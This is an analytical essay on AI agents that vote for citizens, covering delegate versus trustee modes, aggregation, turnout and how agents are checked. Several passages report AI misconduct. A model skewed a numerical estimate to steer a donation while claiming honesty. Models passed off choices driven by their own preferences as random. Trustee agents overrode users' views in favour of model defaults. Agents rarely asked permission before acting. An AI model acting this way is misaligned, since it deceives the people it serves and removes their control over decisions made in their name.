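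That argument has some force for software, because a citizen may have recorded her view months before a vote, while her agent can read the final text of the bill. But Burke told the people who elected him that Parliament represented one nation with one interest, and that he would not support a local interest that conflicted with it. An agent that pursues its owner's personal interest is closer to the kind of advocate he thought did not belong in Parliament.

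Voters could also remove Burke from his seat. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he annoyed his constituents by acting against their wishes and withdrew from the 1780 election, which he could not have won. His patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat elsewhere.

### Four things an agent could follow

Suppose a city council wants to charge people for driving into the centre. In January, a woman tells her agent that she opposes the charge. In May, the council promises to spend the money on buses, and she would now support the charge. But if she read the budget, she would find that it doesn't commit any money to buses, and she would oppose the charge again. She never drives and has asthma, though, so the charge would probably be good for her whatever happens to the money.

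| What the agent follows | Its vote | How to check the vote |
|---|---|---|
| What she said | No | Read her profile |
| What she would say now | Yes | Ask her |
| What she would say if well informed | No | Inform her, then ask her |
| What is good for her | Yes | There is no agreed test |

A delegate follows what a citizen said or what she would say now, and a trustee follows what is good for her. An agent that follows her informed opinion is in between, because it keeps her values but corrects her information.

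Even a delegate has to choose between following what a citizen says and voting as she probably would. In a lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang found that only a quarter of participants conveyed their preferences better through written instructions than through their choices.

Designers sometimes combine these aims without saying which comes first. In a blog post, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) proposes a "representative agent" that would hold a model of a person's values and goals. It would also act as a delegate, overseeing the person's other agents to make sure they act in the person's best interest. If the woman's agent had to vote on the driving charge, it might not be able to follow both her opinion and her interest.

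### Predicting an informed opinion

A citizen's informed opinion is an attractive target because it seems to avoid both ignorance and paternalism. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an older version of the idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004), in which an AI follows the values people would hold if they knew more, were more rational and had more time to think. This is difficult for a voting agent because the model has to predict how a particular person would react to information she has never seen.

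Researchers can test this with deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a group of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. The researchers gave language models 13 demographic facts about each voter, had them answer the survey as that voter, and repeated the survey after giving the models a balanced briefing.

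None of the five models changed its answers the way the people did. On questions about the opposing party, the people became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 moved in the same direction but five to seven times as far. DeepSeek V3 hardly moved, and GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which matter more for a voting agent, but it still moved in the opposite direction from the people on 12 of 47.

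In another test, the researchers replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile, a larger change than real voters showed after learning about the issues. Unlike the models, the voters had also discussed the issues with one another, and a profile of 13 demographic facts leaves out a lot about a person. But the limited profile doesn't easily explain why articles on unrelated subjects made the models less hostile.

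In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used newer models to build agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how they changed.

In a separate experiment with invented Koreans, many agents changed sides during a discussion, but in five of the six models the groups ended with nearly the same opinions even when the agents could not see one another's arguments. A one-line reminder of its starting position made an agent much less likely to change its position. A provider could therefore make an agent more or less likely to change its position by adding or deleting that line, and could call either result the citizen's informed opinion.

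It may be better to inform the actual citizen. *DeliberationBench* (2026) evaluates how language models influence people by comparing the way a model changes their views with the way deliberation changed participants' views in four large American deliberative polls. A provider could test an agent's explanations of bills in this way before letting it explain them to citizens. The citizen would then give her own informed opinion, but she would have to spend the time that the agent was supposed to save.

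### The experiment with invented voters

Fulay and colleagues tested what happens when an agent pursues a voter's interests instead. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then voted on behalf of each person.

The votes covered ten contested policies, such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree: genetically modified food, school vaccination, tariffs, fluoride in water and carbon emissions. Each policy also appeared in a reversed version, so that a model couldn't score well by always voting yes.

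As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it never chose a vote directly. It scored how good each outcome would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term, and the researchers combined the scores:

$$U_{\text{yes}} = \alpha\, u_{\text{short, yes}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long, yes}}$$

$$U_{\text{no}} = \alpha\, u_{\text{short, no}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long, no}}$$

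Each $u$ is one of the model's scores, and $U$ is the total for an outcome. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the long term counts, to 1, where only the short term counts. The trustee votes yes if $U_{\text{yes}}$ is larger than $U_{\text{no}}$, and no otherwise.

Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. With equal weights, both votes score 62.5. If the long term counts for more than half, the agent votes yes, so a weighting that Maria might never see reverses her predicted vote.

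The researchers also used a second method, in which the model scored six successive five-year periods:

$$U_{\text{yes}} = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t}\, u_{\text{yes},t}$$

Here $t$ numbers the periods, starting from 0, and the formula for "no" has the same form. This time a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the long term. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the last period counts for 1/32 as much as the first, and when it is 1, all six count equally. The paper's charts show the average of both methods on one $\alpha$ scale, which makes sense only if the researchers reversed the scale for one of them.

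### What the trustees voted for

Fulay and colleagues found each model's default position by asking it whether a policy would benefit society, without describing a voter. On contested policies, the trustee votes were closer to these defaults than the delegate votes were.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default, long term favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
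| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. Support for the opposite proposal, to limit or reduce immigration, fell from about three in ten voters to one in eight, so a tendency to agree with any proposal cannot alone explain the rise.

Most of the change came from Republicans and people on low incomes. Republicans' delegates agreed with the model's default on 19% of contested votes, while their trustees agreed with it on nearly 62%. Agreement rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Weighted by the number of voters in each group, these figures imply that Republicans account for all of the net change. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those earning over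 $100,000.

Fulay and colleagues interpret the change as bias, but some of it could be a reasonable judgment about people's interests. Margaret, another imaginary Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. But the pension would plainly help her financially, and the trustee scored it higher in both the short and long term.

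The same policies are unlikely to be good for everyone. As a trustee, GPT-4o supported universal healthcare, universal pensions and government housing for homeless people on behalf of practically all 100 voters. Six of those voters earned over $200,000, and some of them would presumably have paid more in tax than they got back. A model that compared each person's costs and benefits should have found a few who would be worse off.

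On the issues where experts agree, trustees usually moved towards the experts. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with experts across these issues rose from 68% to 87% for Republicans and from 79% to 88% for people on low incomes. The smaller models were less reliable. GPT-4o mini's trustees voted to allow genetically modified food for all voters, but also voted to ban it for 97% of them.

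This is the experiment's best evidence for trustees, but the models' defaults already matched expert opinion on almost all of these questions, so a trustee that reasoned well would have cast nearly the same votes as one that just followed its default. Expert opinion is also a poor measure of one person's interests. Even if economists are right that tariffs make a country poorer, a tariff may save the job of a worker in a protected factory. And experts can establish that vaccines are safe without settling whether schools should require them.

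### Evidence from newer models

Because GPT-4o generated both the voters and their opinions, nobody could check whether the delegates voted correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with real people. They also tested an earlier generation of models, and newer ones may have different defaults. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that most newer models' positions on Swiss referendums were closest to those of Die Mitte and the FDP, parties of the centre and centre-right. Grok voted yes on only 3 of 48, which the study attributes to an aversion to change. A trustee built on Grok might therefore favour the status quo rather than lean left.

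Newer models still let their own values affect work they do for other people. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, while repeatedly insisting in its reasoning that it was being honest.

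In a test closer to voting, Betley and colleagues asked models to break a user's tie between two leisure activities by choosing randomly. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had rated more highly themselves, and mostly presented the choice as random. The researchers caution that many of the biases were small and some of the tasks artificial. But a score for how a pension would affect a stranger over 30 years is at least as hard to check as an estimate of the number of spots on the world's giraffes, and the model's values have as much room to influence it.

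### Paternalism and choosing the mode

The best argument for trustees is that a delegate needs an opinion to follow, and people often don't have one. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) points out that citizens have limited time to do the research and gain the technical knowledge an informed preference requires. In the account of their Stanford class, which Poets&Quants for Execs also published, Hall and his colleagues admit that they weren't sure what they thought on many issues. They cite Burke and conclude that an agent has to help interpret people's values "without quietly replacing them with its own".

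When a citizen has no opinion on an issue, a delegate that must vote will fall back on the base model's default, while a trustee has to consider her circumstances. This is a good reason to doubt that delegates are always more faithful, but it doesn't show that a trustee should vote, since a delegate could abstain.

People's immediate preferences can also conflict with their longer-term goals. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants chose between a model's usual answers to personal questions and answers from a version trained to act less like an oracle. They chose the retrained version 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that current models suit immediate preferences and may not serve longer-term goals such as independent reasoning. The difference is small, but a provider that trained agents only on users' ratings would reward what people like at the time.

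The main objection to trustees is that they are paternalistic, because they override a person's choice for her own good. In an election, this also takes away her equal share in the decision. The citizen who opposes a pension on principle still counts as one voter, but her vote goes to the side she opposes. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen to Republicans far more often than to Democrats, so giving everyone a trustee would not be neutral between the parties.

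A trustee that considers only a citizen's personal benefit would also stop people from voting generously. A man without children may want to pay higher taxes for better schools. His agent could vote no because he would lose money, even though he understands and accepts the cost.

A defender of trustees can reply that citizens could choose between a trustee and a delegate for each issue. Someone might want a trustee for water treatment and a delegate for abortion, much as people let an engineer choose their pipes but not the town they live in. If citizens make this choice freely and can reverse it, the charge of paternalism is much weaker, because the agent is using a power they gave it.

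This is the most defensible way to use a trustee, but some bills are hard to categorize. A bill on school vaccination is partly about medicine and partly about parents' rights, and whoever assigns it to a category may decide how the agent votes. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* found that models struggle to tell when a user's preferences settle a question, so the agent can't reliably categorize bills itself.

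A citizen's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that people who helped design their agents endorsed the agents' views as their own, even when they and their agents clearly expressed those views differently. The study warns that people may examine their agent's reasons less closely when it acts for them. Someone who enjoyed setting up her agent might switch it to trustee mode because she trusts it too much.

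A provider that offers a trustee mode should tell citizens whose good the agent pursues and how it weighs the short term against the long term. It should also warn a citizen before the agent votes against an opinion she has recorded. For anyone who hasn't chosen a mode, a delegate that abstains when it lacks information is the safer default, because a citizen can recognise its mistakes by comparing its votes with her own opinions. When a trustee votes against her opinion, she can't easily tell whether it made a mistake or knew better.

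## Whose preferences are counted and how the votes are combined

When an agent abstains, its citizen is left out of the count, as is anyone who has no agent and doesn't vote. The total then includes only people who voted themselves or whose agents voted for them, and it may be a poor guide to what everyone else wants. If citizens with agents can also vote in person, their own ballot has to replace the agent's, or they would vote twice.

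### How many people take part

Fund investors make little use of the influence they already have. Vanguard, an American asset manager, lets investors in some of its funds choose a ready-made policy for voting their shares. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible retail investors chose one in the pilot.

Participation has grown since then. By July 2025, more than 82,000 shareholders had chosen a policy, and the programme covered nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion eligible, or about 3.4% (Vanguard, 2025). In an October report, Vanguard (2025) expected participation to pass 10% among clients who hold the funds directly with it. But Vanguard (2026) now counts 22 million eligible investors, so even 10% participation would leave out almost 20 million of them.

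These figures suggest that few people may sign up for an AI agent if it requires a long interview, which is much more work than choosing among five policies.

Turnout in DAOs can appear very low or fairly high, depending on what researchers count. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites one study that found turnout had fallen to 1–2% of eligible voters, and another that found an average of 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) covers ten organisations, including dxDAO, where participation was 5.8% and 864 proposals received 3,161 votes, an average of fewer than four each.

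*Democracy for DAOs* (2025), by contrast, found average participation of about 64% in DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain network. That is a share of voting power, though, most of which can come from a few large holders. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) confirms that participation is typically higher when measured by voting power than by number of holders. It also found that about 60% of ENS token holders voted, directly or through a human delegate, in the average vote, so delegation can bring in many people who would not vote themselves.

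### Default agents and abstention

A city could give every resident an agent by default and let them opt out. The main argument for this is that low turnout gives small, motivated groups too much power.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested whether AI stand-ins could undo the effect of abstention on a vote's result. It used data from a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on which local projects to fund from a public budget. From survey answers, the researchers identified voters with traits typical of people likely to abstain: weak digital skills (36% of voters), little interest in politics (48%) or little trust in institutions (27%). They removed these voters' ballots, had language models vote in their place, and compared the winning projects with those chosen by all the voters.

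The stand-ins brought the result closer to the original, and helped more when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced voters in general. But they predicted individual ballots very poorly in the actual Aarau vote, where residents had many projects to choose from. The models' choices matched people's only 5.7% of the time on the researchers' measure, compared with 84.5% in American presidential elections with two options. The lists of winning projects matched more closely, at about 70% on average under two proportional voting rules.

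One of those rules, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it with their shares. This method tends to fund more projects, which makes a match more likely, but it still did better than a simple popularity count after the researchers corrected for this. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might predict individual ballots better.

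The experiment's "abstainers" had all voted and given survey answers, including which kinds of projects they cared about. Real abstainers leave no such record, so their default agents would have little information besides demographics and the base model's own position.

People also abstain for different reasons. A resident who can't use the website may welcome an agent. But one who distrusts the city council may be refusing to take part, and an agent would make him appear to endorse a process he rejects. Others may sensibly leave a decision about a playground to the people who use it. Where a vote requires a quorum, abstaining can defeat a proposal. Compound, a DAO for lending, requires at least 400,000 of its tokens to be voted, and default agents would meet that threshold every time.

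The city can't tell these people apart without asking them. It could offer everyone an agent that casts no ballot until its owner accepts it, and publish how many people voted, how many used agents and how many did neither. This respects abstention, but judging by Vanguard's figures, it would leave most non-voters out.

The case for a default agent is stronger in a mutual fund, because the manager already votes the shares of investors who express no view. The agent would replace the manager's judgment rather than cast votes that would otherwise not be cast. It would still need some information about the investor to improve on the manager's judgment.

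### Votes weighted by money

In a public election, every citizen's ballot counts equally. Companies usually weight votes by shares and DAOs by tokens, so agents for small holders may raise turnout without changing any result. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.5% of them the contributors (the people who work on the project) held enough votes on average to decide alone. Other voters in those DAOs could be outvoted even if their agents represented them perfectly.

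Fulay and colleagues keep votes weighted by money in their proposal for mutual funds. An investor's voting power is their share of all the money in the fund:

$$v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the amount that investor $i$ has put in. An AI representative then estimates the probability $\pi_i(x_i, p_k)$ that this investor would support proposal $p_k$, given their recorded preferences $x_i$. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's voting power and adds up the results:

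$$\text{predicted support} = \sum_i v_i\, \pi_i(x_i, p_k)$$

The fund can split its shares between yes and no in proportion to this total, or cast them all with the majority.

The usual argument for weighting votes by stake is that people with more money in a company have more to lose. This works well for a vote on a merger. But Fulay and colleagues also want agents to capture ethical preferences, such as views on climate policy, and weighting gives a rich investor's ethical views more influence than a poor investor's. A fund could at least publish the result by number of investors alongside the result by stake.

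The alternative they discuss is an "investor assembly" of about 150 randomly chosen shareholders, who would study the issues and write voting guidelines for the manager. Its members would be better informed than most investors, but nearly all investors would have no direct say. Fulay and colleagues suggest that agents could complement such assemblies. They also call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too strong, given the provider's control over them.

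### Rounding predictions or adding them

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each investor's probability of supporting a proposal to a yes or no before adding up the votes. This choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a fund has 100 investors with equal stakes, of whom 60 are 55% likely to support a proposal and 40 are 10% likely to. Rounding gives the proposal 60 votes, a majority, while adding the unrounded probabilities gives it 37.

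| | Sixty investors at 55% | Forty investors at 10% | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round each investor to a vote | 60 yes | 0 yes | 60% |
| Add the probabilities | 33 yes | 4 yes | 37% |

Rounding counts sixty people who barely lean towards yes as certain supporters. If the fund then casts all its shares with the majority, it votes unanimously yes even though expected support is 37%. The result also depends on the size of each person's stake. If each of the other forty people held three times as much as each of the sixty, support would be 33% with rounding and 25% without, and the proposal would fail either way.

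Adding the probabilities gives the better estimate of average support, provided they are well calibrated, meaning that about 55 of every 100 people rated at 55% would vote yes. If the investors also decided independently, a majority would favor the proposal only about once in a thousand votes. But if the sixty were all waiting for the same piece of news, such as a recommendation from the board, they would vote together, and the proposal would pass 55% of the time, even though average support was still 37%. To tell which side is likely to win, the fund also needs to know how closely the investors' opinions are linked.

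Adding probabilities also makes an investor's influence depend on how predictable they are. Someone whose agent predicts a yes vote with 95% probability moves the total nine times as far from an even split as someone whose agent predicts one with 55% probability, even if both would vote yes when asked. In a public election, this would violate the rule of one person, one vote. The sixty investors' agents could instead ask them how to vote, which would take some of their time but produce real votes.

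### Duplicate agents

If each agent has one vote, a person with ten agents has ten votes. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, and Habermolt's deliberations are small enough that a few copies could decide the winner. *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy* (Voinea et al., 2026) warns that AI agents posing as people can fabricate "synthetic majorities" in online debate. One of the paper's criteria for legitimate political communication is that its origin can be verified.

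Votes weighted by money don't have this problem, because an investor who divides 1,000 tokens among ten agents still has 1,000 votes. This helps explain why anonymous online organisations favour such weighting. A platform that gives everyone an equal vote has to check that each ballot comes from a different person, for instance against an official identity document. The Cypriot party's app does this by admitting only verified citizens.

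The check should apply to the ballot, since owning several agents does no harm if only one can vote. The check doesn't show that the agent votes as its owner wishes, or that the owner hasn't sold the vote. It also requires people to identify themselves to someone, which some will refuse to do.

### Telling the agent more, or more than the truth

Citizens can also gain influence through what they tell their own agents. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analysed a game in which two people each decide how much to reveal to an agent. The position an agent is expected to take is a mixture of its owner's real preference and the model's default:

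$$E[\theta'] = \lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

Here $\theta$ is the owner's preference, $\mu$ is the default, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the owner reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants that decision to be close to their own preference but also wants to spend little effort explaining that preference.

Suppose the model's default is to spend 50% of a street budget on trees. Alice wants 80% and Bob wants 60%. If Alice explains her view well enough to move her agent halfway from the default to her preference, it votes for 65%. Bob says nothing, so his agent votes for 50%, and the group spends the average, 57.5%. Although Bob made no effort, this is closer to what he wants than the 70% they would have spent if both had voted for themselves.

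If Bob wanted 20% instead, Alice's explanations would move the decision further from what he wants, so he would have a reason to explain himself too. Chen and colleagues show that people on opposite sides of the default reveal more than people on the same side, but nobody reveals everything. People whose preferences match the base model's defaults get a suitable agent without any effort, while others have to spend time correcting theirs. On many issues, conservatives would probably have more correcting to do.

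The people in this game can keep quiet but can't lie. If they could, Alice could claim to want 100% for trees, which would move her agent's request to 75% and the decision to 62.5%, closer to the 80% she really wants. Averaging rewards exaggeration. In a larger group, choosing the median request would remove most of the incentive, because someone already above the median can't move it by asking for more. A yes-or-no vote also gives citizens no reason to exaggerate once the agent has the right answer, but adding up probabilities does, because a citizen who sounds certain counts for more.

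*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested the effects of exaggeration in 5,947 discussions between agents that represented invented people. Each group divided a budget among four AI safety priorities, and another model revised the draft during the discussion. The researchers measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted.

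Agents had more influence when they stated their person's preferred numbers than when they didn't. Agents told to exaggerate those numbers also gained influence, but less than agents that stated them honestly. This is reassuring, but it may not hold for a citizen who deceives her own agent, because the agents in the experiment had interviewed the people they represented and exaggerated only to the other agents.

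Other instructions gave people more influence without any dishonesty. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages or were less cooperative. Those that spoke later in the discussion also had more influence. Whether they argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

### Better and worse agents

In the same experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. A weak agent can misjudge what its owner wants in a ballot without discussion, but it still casts one full vote, whereas in a discussion it can also lose the argument.

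People may not notice when a weaker model represents them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, after interviewing each for less than ten minutes. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it secretly gave each person an even chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model.

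People with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

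The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small items, so the results may not apply to politics. But sellers can compare prices to see whether their agent did badly, while citizens have no similar way to find out that their agent argued badly about a housing plan. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in the market once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices, whereas instructions to be uncooperative did have one in the budget discussions.

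A public body could give everyone the same model so that nobody could pay for a better one, but every agent would then share that model's defaults. If citizens bring their own agents, a platform could have the agents vote without discussion, which would limit the influence of those that argue well.

### How Habermolt chooses a statement

Habermolt combines its agents' rankings with the Schulze method, which counts, for each pair of statements, how many agents prefer one to the other. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. It ranks A above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

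Low and colleagues compared this method with nine other ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. They wanted a statement that was representative, so that the agents would recognise it as their own, and actionable, so that a policymaker could draft a policy from it. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged both qualities. For representativeness, the models read each agent's profile and opinion and judged whether that agent would prefer the new statement to a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions. They scored actionability from 1 to 5.

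| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings, counted by another rule | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| A single model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| The baseline itself | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade representativeness against actionability. A statement with a deadline and a named authority would plausibly lose some supporters, but the evidence for a steep trade-off comes mainly from the GPT judge. The Claude judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as Habermolt's and much more actionable. The size of the trade-off is unclear because the study had only ten deliberations and no human judges.

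One suggestion is that a platform could have a model make the winning statement more specific. The agents should then rank the new version, because they never approved the details the model added.

Starting new statements in the middle of each ranking favours earlier statements, although Low and colleagues call that position unbiased. If most agents have placed an older statement in the top half of their rankings, it automatically beats a new one until enough of them rank again.

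### Whether people accept the result

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* also had 746 Americans try three ways of setting an AI safety budget. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and took their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent took their place and 6.1 with the single AI.

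The study reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, based on a questionnaire after each process. When participants compared all three processes directly, agents closed somewhat more than half of the gap. Participants judged the process with an agent about as fair as taking part themselves. However, they never discussed the budget with other humans, and they split evenly when the researchers asked whether they would prefer that to having an agent.

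Some participants complained that the others had "steamrolled" their agent, and those with less cooperative agents liked being represented more. Providers competing for customers would therefore have a reason to make their agents pushier, which would also give those agents more influence over the result. The researchers suggest giving every agent the same limited number of turns to speak, but they have not tested whether this would make influence more equal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes how hostile inputs can also distort a combined result.

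## How citizens instruct, check and withdraw their agents

A citizen who dislikes how her agent votes can give it new instructions, stop a vote before it counts, or withdraw its mandate. Each of these controls takes some of the attention that the agent was meant to save her.

| Control | What the citizen has to do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of subject and duration | Make a few choices at the start and renew the mandate when it runs out | A bill belongs to two subjects, or the mandate renews itself |
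| Standing instructions | Think ahead about cases that may never arise | The instructions don't fit the case, or two of them conflict |
| Questions before a vote | Answer each one before the deadline | The agent is sure but wrong, or she doesn't reply |
| Preview and veto period | Look at every planned vote | She stops looking, and the agent takes her silence as approval |
| Report | Read what the agent did and why | It comes too late for that vote |
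| Revision | Find the mistake and explain it | Few people do it, and earlier votes stand |
| Withdrawal | Decide once, then vote herself | She doesn't know that she has a reason to withdraw |

### Limits and standing instructions

Germany's Pirate Party polled its members on policy through a website called LiquidFeedback, where they could hand their vote to another member on everything, on one area such as environmental policy, or on a single issue (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015, *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*). A citizen could limit a software agent in the same way, for example by letting it vote by itself on transport but not on taxes.

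A time limit takes even less effort. If the mandate lapses after a year, the citizen has to decide once a year whether to renew it. Without a time limit, an agent could keep voting based on an interview the citizen has forgotten, or after she has died. The provider would lose customers whenever people forgot to renew, so it has a reason to make renewal automatic.

How much people want an agent to do alone depends on the task. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that students using a general-purpose agent gave it wide freedom for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to others. The students regretted unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output. The paper recommends letting users set an agent's freedom separately for different tasks. A vote is usually irreversible once the count is over, so citizens who share the students'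 attitudes might want to confirm most votes, which would leave the agent little to do. Giving the agent more freedom would also give it more opportunities to depart from their expectations, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out.

Standing instructions tell the agent what to do in cases the citizen can foresee, such as "never vote to sell public land" or "ask me before voting on abortion". Models follow clear rules well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies that settled whether to act or to ask the user first. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and the few errors were all unnecessary questions. But these tests used made-up office operations and retail transactions, in which the right answer followed directly from the rule. It is harder to tell whether leasing a park to a developer for 99 years counts as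 selling public land. An instruction to ask before voting on abortion is safer than one to ask about "anything important to me", because the agent can more easily recognise when it applies.

### When the agent should ask

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed that an agent should ask its owner when it is unsure how she would vote and the issue matters, and otherwise vote without asking her. Buterin worries that people tire of making decisions. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* quotes him as saying that if people have to decide something every week, they take part eagerly for the first month and then lose interest.

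His proposal can become a rule that weighs the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake. The agent should ask when

$$q \times w > k$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the agent's vote would be wrong, $w$ is how much a wrong vote would matter to the citizen, and $k$ is the burden of asking her. Comparing $w$ and $k$ requires a common unit, which could be minutes, with $w$ as the time she would willingly spend to prevent the wrong vote.

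Suppose a question takes a citizen three minutes to answer. On a vote about street signs, her agent is 55% sure of her view, and she would give up to five minutes to prevent a mistake. The expected loss is 0.45 × 5, or 2.25 minutes, so the agent votes without asking her. On a vote about closing the local hospital, the agent is 90% sure, but she would give an hour to prevent a mistake. The expected loss is 0.1 × 60, or six minutes, so the agent asks. An agent that applied Buterin's two conditions separately might not ask about the hospital, because it is fairly sure of her answer.

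When an agent casts many votes, asking the citizen about a few of them prevents only a modest share of its errors. If it casts 200 votes with an average confidence of 80%, and its confidence is accurate, it will get about 40 wrong. Asking about the ten votes on which it is least certain, at 55% confidence, would prevent 4.5 errors on average, because it would have got 45% of those votes wrong. Asking about ten randomly chosen votes would prevent two on average.

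That still leaves 35.5 errors. On a yes-or-no vote, an agent that picks the likelier answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so one question prevents at most half an error on average. Halving the 40 errors would take at least 40 questions, or two hours at three minutes each. The citizen might do just as well by spending those two hours improving the profile, which would also help with next year's votes.

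The calculation assumes that she answers every question in time and knows what she thinks. If she answers only six of the ten, the questions prevent 2.7 errors. The calculation also assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that reported 80% confidence but was right only 62% of the time, as the Stanford students' agents were, would make 76 errors in 200 votes. It would never ask her about many of those votes because its confidence in them was high.

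Importance is even harder for the agent to judge, because $w$ has to measure how much the citizen minds being misrepresented, and the agent can learn that only from her. She could rate a list of subjects once, when she sets up the agent. If $w$ measured only her ballot's effect on the result, the agent would never ask her, because one ballot almost never changes the result of a large election.

The rule also demands more time from some citizens than from others. In the Brazilian experiment, models predicted conservatives' choices less well than liberals', so a conservative's agent should ask more questions. If the provider gave everyone the same ten questions, conservatives would end up with more wrong votes than liberals. If providers choose $k$, those that advertise effortless voting have a reason to set it too high.

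### Whether agents ask in practice

Models ask the user less often when they carry out a task than when they only judge a proposed action. Pochampally tested ten models on short scenarios about everyday tasks, such as deleting files and sending messages. In one test, the model judged whether to go ahead with a proposed action, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In another, it had to carry out the same scenario with software tools and could ask the user first. Every model asked less often in the second test. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases in the first test and 4.2% in the second.

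The two tests differed in several ways, including that only the first mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Even so, a provider can't learn how often its agent will consult people by asking the model when it would. Small changes to the prompt can matter too. When Pochampally gave one model the same decision in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which it chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points.

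Some of the models' priorities also differed from people's. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted to confirm actions that others would see, but in DelegationBench, whether others would see the result had almost no effect on the models' judgments. Many DAO votes are public, so an agent that gives visibility as little weight might cast an embarrassing vote without checking with its user first.

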